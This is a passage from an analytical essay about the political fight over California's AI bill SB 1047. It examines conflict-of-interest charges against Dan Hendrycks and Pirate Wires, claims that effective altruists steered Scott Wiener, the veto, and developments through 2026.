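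Hendrycks's admirers concluded the opposite, that money had never been his motive. His other advisory roles give this some support. He had advised Elon Musk's company xAI since 2023, and TIME reports that he says he holds no equity in it and takes a salary of $1 a year, to avoid conflicts of interest. When he became an adviser to the data company Scale AI in November 2024, he again took no equity, and he told Goldman that the job paid $12 a year.

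But if Hendrycks knew that equity in an AI company would compromise him, as the xAI arrangement suggests, it is unclear why he held any in Gray Swan while he was campaigning for the bill. Perhaps he thought a security start-up was different from a developer that the bill would regulate. He gave up the shares only after people had begun to attack him for owning them, when keeping them would have hurt the bill. That is good evidence that he cared more about the bill than about the shares by then, but little evidence of how he had weighed the two before the attacks began.

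After the veto, one supporter of the bill overstated Hendrycks's sacrifice, writing that he had given away about $20 million in AI company equity because "trolls" had tried to turn it into a conflict of interest. The same writer later added that the Gray Swan stake was worth far less. The $20 million was xAI equity that Hendrycks says he turned down, not equity he gave away. "Trolls" is also an unfair word for Gorrell, who quoted Hendrycks's replies and corrected his own mistakes.

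The timing of the divestment was lucky for the bill's supporters. Pirate Wires would have had a much stronger conflict-of-interest story if Hendrycks had still owned his shares in August, when the amendments brought the outside audits forward to 2026.

### The same test for Pirate Wires

Hendrycks's challenge to the venture capitalists also applies to Solana, who worked for one of their firms, Founders Fund. The firm had bought shares in OpenAI, which publicly opposed SB 1047 in August 2024. It had also backed Scale AI, and in 2024 it led investment rounds in Cognition, the start-up behind the coding agent Devin. By the standard Gorrell applied to Hendrycks, Solana had a conflict of interest, because readers relied on his judgement about what to publish and his employer owned part of a company that the bill would have regulated.

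Solana's interest was less direct than Hendrycks's. Hendrycks owned part of Gray Swan, whereas Solana's known interest was a salary, and no one has shown that his pay depended on his firm's investments in AI. One of those investments, Scale AI, might have gained some business from the bill, because it was already evaluating models for safety. An editor also has less influence over a law than an expert who helps to draft it, which is a good reason to hold Hendrycks to the stricter standard. There is no evidence that Gorrell had any stake in the outcome.

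Pirate Wires comes off worse on disclosure. Gorrell told readers about Hendrycks's company, his title there and the grants CAIS had received from Open Philanthropy, but did not mention Founders Fund. Solana's job there was no secret, and regular subscribers would have known about it, but someone who followed a link from X to an exposé about hidden interests might not have. Solana had written only two weeks earlier that readers trust a publication more when it is open about its biases, so by his own account, adding a sentence to disclose his job would have done him no harm.

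Solana's insistence that Pirate Wires is fully independent does not rule out a conflict of interest, which exists whether or not the stake has any influence. For the same reason, Hendrycks could not clear himself by insisting that he had no plans to sell audits. Hendrycks gave up his shares, while Solana kept both jobs.

Pirate Wires's ties to venture capital don't make Gorrell's article wrong. Gray Swan itself confirmed Hendrycks's stake in the company.

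## The claim that effective altruists steered Scott Wiener, and what the coverage achieved

Gorrell had written about one man's shares in one company. In August, Ball made the broader accusation in Pirate Wires that effective altruists had long influenced Wiener himself. Solana had wondered in May whether someone was pulling the strings, and Ball tried to back up that suspicion.

### Ball's argument

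Ball was trying to explain why Wiener, who hoped to represent San Francisco in Congress, kept defending a bill that much of the city's technology industry hated. He wrote that Open Philanthropy had given CAIS nearly $10 million, and that CAIS had then drafted the bill "in all but name". By late 2023 Open Philanthropy had also given about $5 million to the YIMBY ("yes in my back yard") movement, which campaigns for more housebuilding and has Wiener as one of its champions. One nonprofit, California YIMBY, had received $500,000 of this by the time it sponsored SB 10, a housing bill of Wiener's that became law in 2021. Ball concluded that Wiener and the effective altruists were old allies, and he thought this helped to explain why Wiener backed a bill that almost everyone outside EA opposed.

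He also blamed the California legislature's habit of regulating technology for the whole country. A speaker on Tech Policy Press independently supported that explanation, describing a feeling throughout the debate on SB 1047 that California had to act because so much of the AI industry was there and Congress had done nothing. But to the extent that this belief explains Wiener's persistence, EA influence isn't needed to explain it.

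Ball thought Washington had handled the subject better. Legislators had first turned to AI safety groups, he wrote, because "they were the only ones who showed up". The US Senate then held forums with more than 150 people with varied views, and in May 2024 its working group largely advised against rushing into onerous rules. Ball called Sacramento an "ideological monoculture" by comparison. He had a point about how the bill began, but by August Wiener had argued with the critics in public and rewritten much of the bill to meet their objections.

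### Funding, access, authorship and control

Ball's word "influence" could mean that effective altruists funded a group that worked on the bill, that Wiener listened to their views, that they wrote some of the bill's text, or that they decided its contents. There is good evidence for the first three, but poor evidence that they decided the bill's contents.

No one disputes that Open Philanthropy funded CAIS, although the exact sums given here come from Ball. The housing grants matter much less, because by Ball's account they went to groups that agreed with Wiener about housing, not to Wiener. They also can't explain why he sided with effective altruists against the technology industry, since the industry also liked his position on housing. The journalist Kelsey Piper (2024), who interviewed him about SB 1047, wrote that his bills on housing and public safety had made him one of the industry's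 favourite legislators.

The best evidence of access comes from Scott Alexander, a supporter of the bill who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. He recalls that someone asked his ex-girlfriend to explain AI risk to a state senator, and that she worked out what to say on the drive to the senator's office. A few months later she heard that the senator had taken it to heart. Alexander also quotes a New York Times report that Wiener got the idea for the bill at "A.I. salons" in San Francisco, where researchers, entrepreneurs, activists and amateur philosophers discussed the technology. As a supporter of the bill, Alexander had no reason to invent evidence for Ball. But his story is about persuasion and doesn't involve a grant to a housing group.

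Wiener gave his reasons to Semafor in February 2024. He said that outsiders did not know exactly what the AI companies were doing, that some took safety less seriously than others, and that people had worried about the safety protocols at one large corporation. A person could come to believe this without any contact with effective altruists, but an AI safety advocate would probably have told him the same things, so it isn't clear from the interview who convinced him.

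The CAIS Action Fund helped draft the bill, but did not do so alone. Alexander credits Economic Security California Action's network with CalCompute, the public computing cluster, and says "someone made some kind of deal" to combine its wish list with the safety advocates'. He jokes that it "isn't part of our conspiracy". Ball mentioned neither Economic Security California Action nor Encode Justice, the bill's other co-sponsor.

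"Steering" implies control, and the evidence here is mostly against effective altruists having controlled Wiener. He gave up the Frontier Model Division in August, and many of that month's amendments came from Anthropic. Ball might have counted Anthropic as another EA-aligned company, but it was asking for a weaker bill.

Ball also wrote that earlier in 2024 CAIS had proposed stringent regulation of models trained with more than 10^23 operations. The attribution to CAIS is unconfirmed. If it is right, it weakens his argument, because the threshold in SB 1047 was a thousand times higher, and an organisation in control of the bill would hardly have settled for that. CAIS may have taken what it could get and hoped for more later, as an ordinary lobby group would.

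### Supporters and opponents

Ball's claim that almost all the "relevant parties" outside EA opposed the bill was closer to the truth for investors than for anyone else. He and Alexander between them name most of the prominent people and organisations on each side:

| | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | xAI; Anthropic, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta |
| Researchers | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio | Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li, Yann LeCun |
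| Investors and founders | Elon Musk | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator, Ron Conway, Reid Hoffman |
| Politicians | Large majorities in both houses in Sacramento | Nancy Pelosi, Zoe Lofgren, Ro Khanna |
| Others | The actors' union SAG-AFTRA | AI trade groups |

Ball said that Hinton, Bengio and a few start-ups, "often EA-aligned", lent credibility to the doomers. This makes his claim partly circular, because if supporting the bill is a reason to count someone as part of the EA camp, few supporters will remain outside it.

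The actors who supported the bill are harder to fit into this account. According to Astral Codex Ten, their union's letter to Newsom was mostly about AI copying their voices and taking their jobs. After the veto, Ball wrote that Encode Justice had recruited more than a hundred of the union's members, some of whom dismissed the idea of catastrophic risk and simply disliked AI. If so, they were supporters from outside EA with their own reasons. They joined late in the fight, so Ball could not have considered them in August.

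His argument also doesn't account for the rest of the legislature. Open Philanthropy's history with Wiener might explain why one senator was stubborn, but the Senate first passed the bill 32 to 1, and no one has reported such a history with most of the senators who voted for it.

Both sides commissioned polls to show that the public agreed with them. Alexander says the opponents' poll was biased, and parodies its question as asking whether people supported a "HORRIBLE BILL" that would "DEVASTATE INNOVATION" by creating a giant bureaucracy. Supporters and opponents then agreed on the wording for another poll, which makes it the better guide. In that poll, Californians backed the bill by 62 per cent to 25, with strong support among Democrats, Republicans and technology workers. Most respondents had probably never read the bill, so the result shows that they liked the idea of such a law, but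 is little evidence of whether this one was well drafted. Even so, it makes support for the bill hard to dismiss as a peculiarity of effective altruists.

### Whether it matters who was behind the bill

The main weakness of Ball's approach is that a bill's backers don't determine whether it is any good. The July text was unclear about full shutdown, and would have been just as unclear whoever had written it. Ball knew this, and his separate arguments about open models and liability were much better than his argument about who influenced Wiener.

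The best reply is that the public should know who writes its laws. Legislators can't check every technical claim, so they rely on experts, and voters need to know who those experts are and who pays them. This matters most when a law leaves much to be decided later. Ball pointed out that people who help draft a law are often well placed to get jobs enforcing it. Someone who distrusted CAIS therefore had good reason to ask who would sit on the bill's board and write its guidance. This justifies reporting on the backers, but not treating their identity as an objection to the bill.

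The same rule should apply to opponents. Alexander quotes a report that Pelosi and other members of Congress relied on a Fortune article by Fei-Fei Li without mentioning that she had founded a billion-dollar AI start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz. Ball didn't mention the start-up either, and listed Li as an academic along with Yann LeCun, who was also Meta's chief AI scientist.

Alexander's own explanation of the veto, like Ball's explanation of the bill, relies on a guess about a politician's motive. He suggests that Newsom was repaying Ron Conway, an investor who had given $200,000 to help him survive a recall campaign in 2021 and who "apparently lobbied against the bill". The donation and apparent lobbying may indicate that Conway had access to Newsom, but they don't establish why Newsom vetoed the bill.

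### What the newsletter changed

Pirate Wires can claim some credit for Hendrycks's decision to give up his Gray Swan shares, which Ball noted came after its coverage. Hendrycks was already under attack over the company before Gorrell published, so he might have given up the shares anyway, but the article probably made it harder for him to wait.

There is no comparable evidence that the newsletter affected the votes or the veto. The fight was well under way before most of the newsletter's articles appeared. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024), published two days before Friedman's cheat sheet, already called the bill a flashpoint, and in it Wiener likened the quarrel to the Jets and the Sharks, the rival gangs in *West Side Story*. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which Garry Tan runs, had far more money and better connections than a newsletter, and they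 campaigned under their own names. When Pirate Wires reported in August that academics and politicians were "joining silicon valley" in opposition, it was describing a movement that others had built.

The influence of Li's article is documented. Members of Congress cited it in their letter, Pelosi cited Li in her statement, and Newsom put Li on a new board of advisers on the day of the veto. No one has produced similar evidence of influence for anything in Pirate Wires. Alexander based his history of the fight on sources among the bill's supporters, who had good reason to name their opponents. He blames Conway, Hoffman, Tan, Pelosi and Andreessen Horowitz, but never mentions Solana or his newsletter. He mentions Hendrycks's shares in the complaint about "trolls" and in a footnote on Gray Swan, but doesn't name Gorrell.

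The newsletter may have had an effect that left no record. Many of its readers were founders and investors, who could have repeated an argument they read there in a call to the governor's office. This is plausible, but they could equally have repeated an argument from anything else they read that summer.

Newsom's stated reason for the veto was also quite different from the newsletter's arguments. He wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He objected that the bill covered too little, whereas Friedman and Ball thought it would do too much. They shared only a general worry about innovation, as did nearly every opponent. In that passage, Newsom mentioned neither Hendrycks's shares nor effective altruism.

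Alexander thinks this reason was a pretext, since opponents had themselves insisted on limiting the bill to large developers. He may be right, but even if Newsom had a hidden motive, that isn't evidence that he got it from Pirate Wires. The veto was no great surprise, since prediction markets had given the bill only a 33 per cent chance the day before.

### After the veto

Ball had predicted that if the bill failed, Wiener and the doomers would probably blame "shadowy billionaires" and dark money. Alexander more or less did. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in "oversight of massive corporations". A popular AI hacker house celebrated with an "SB 1047 Veto Party", according to *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers* (Zeff, 2025).

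Ball took a different tone in a post that Astral Codex Ten quotes, calling the AI safety movement "a long-term friend" of anyone who wants technology to improve the world. That is hard to reconcile with the "toxic mixture" he had described in Pirate Wires. He suggested splitting SB 1047 into smaller parts, such as transparency rules, audits or whistleblower protections. Alexander doubted that any opponents would accept a weaker bill, since they had ignored the concessions already made.

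Events favoured Ball. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which protects whistleblowers. It took effect on 1 January 2026, and Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that Wiener soon recommended it as a national standard. By October 2025 Ball was trying to persuade safety advocates to accept a deal on federal pre-emption, under which a national law would override state ones. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* argued against it.

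Suspicion about hidden backers continued after the bill failed. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that in October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and held it chiefly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy". Regulatory capture means getting the state to write rules that suit a company, usually at its rivals' expense. SB 1047 is a poor example of this, since Anthropic had pressed Wiener to weaken it. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Hoffman, who had opposed the bill, defended Anthropic, so opposing SB 1047 evidently didn't require believing that its supporters were frauds.

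That same week OpenAI drew criticism for its treatment of Encode, formerly Encode Justice. Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*, reports that Nathan Calvin, who had moved to Encode from the CAIS Action Fund, said OpenAI had served him with two subpoenas in August, one for Encode and one for himself. The Decoder reports that OpenAI tried to link Encode to Elon Musk, whom it was fighting in court. Calvin replied that Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the subpoenas were a normal part of the Musk case. According to Zeff (2025), in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, Sacks and Kwon each suggested that some safety advocates were serving themselves or billionaires behind the scenes. Ball had pointed to Open Philanthropy, but the supposed funder was now Musk. Calvin's change of job gives some support to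 Ball's picture of a small, close-knit network, although people in most lobbies move between allied groups.

In September 2026 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel made a similar charge about Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic with a public warning about extinction. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) accepted that Coxon's fears were sincere but argued that an EA network had helped to stage the announcement. Pirate Wires was still mocking people with such fears that autumn, in a post about a small Bay Area group whose members expect AI to kill everyone soon and who allegedly hold orgies. It also ran an explainer on new research into how AI models reason.

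By then the companies had changed sides. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on a Saturday in September. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day in December. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed outside audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Sacks again called this regulatory capture, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), a summary of the Axios report.

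The charge that AI regulation is a plot by big AI companies is more plausible now than it was in 2024. Alexander could answer then that OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047. That answer doesn't work for a plan that the leading laboratories broadly support. But a pause would slow the leaders first, which is a strange thing for them to want if they are only trying to hold off rivals.

Ball had called the technology community arguably the most important interest group for anyone seeking to represent San Francisco in Congress, and thought Wiener might find he had "miscalculated badly". In November 2026 Wiener won Nancy Pelosi's old seat, beating Connie Chan, a city supervisor whom Pelosi had endorsed (CBS News, *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*). His fight over AI seems to have helped him raise money. Pho (2026), in *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety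 world’s congressional pick*, describes him as the AI-safety movement's candidate. Zhou and Gilman (2026), in *Scott Wiener’s experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole*, counted at least $18 million spent to back him, compared with $5 million for Chan.

Some of that money came from the AI industry. Public First Action, an advocacy group that Anthropic substantially funds, reportedly put in another $3 million in October (Zhou, 2026, *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift*). Chan questioned Wiener's independence in a debate that month (Zhou, 2026, *Scott Wiener, Connie Chan spar over AI at debate*). This is a much more direct financial link than the housing grants Ball wrote about, and it is fair to ask how it will affect Wiener's votes in Congress, but it cannot explain why he introduced SB 1047 more than two years earlier.
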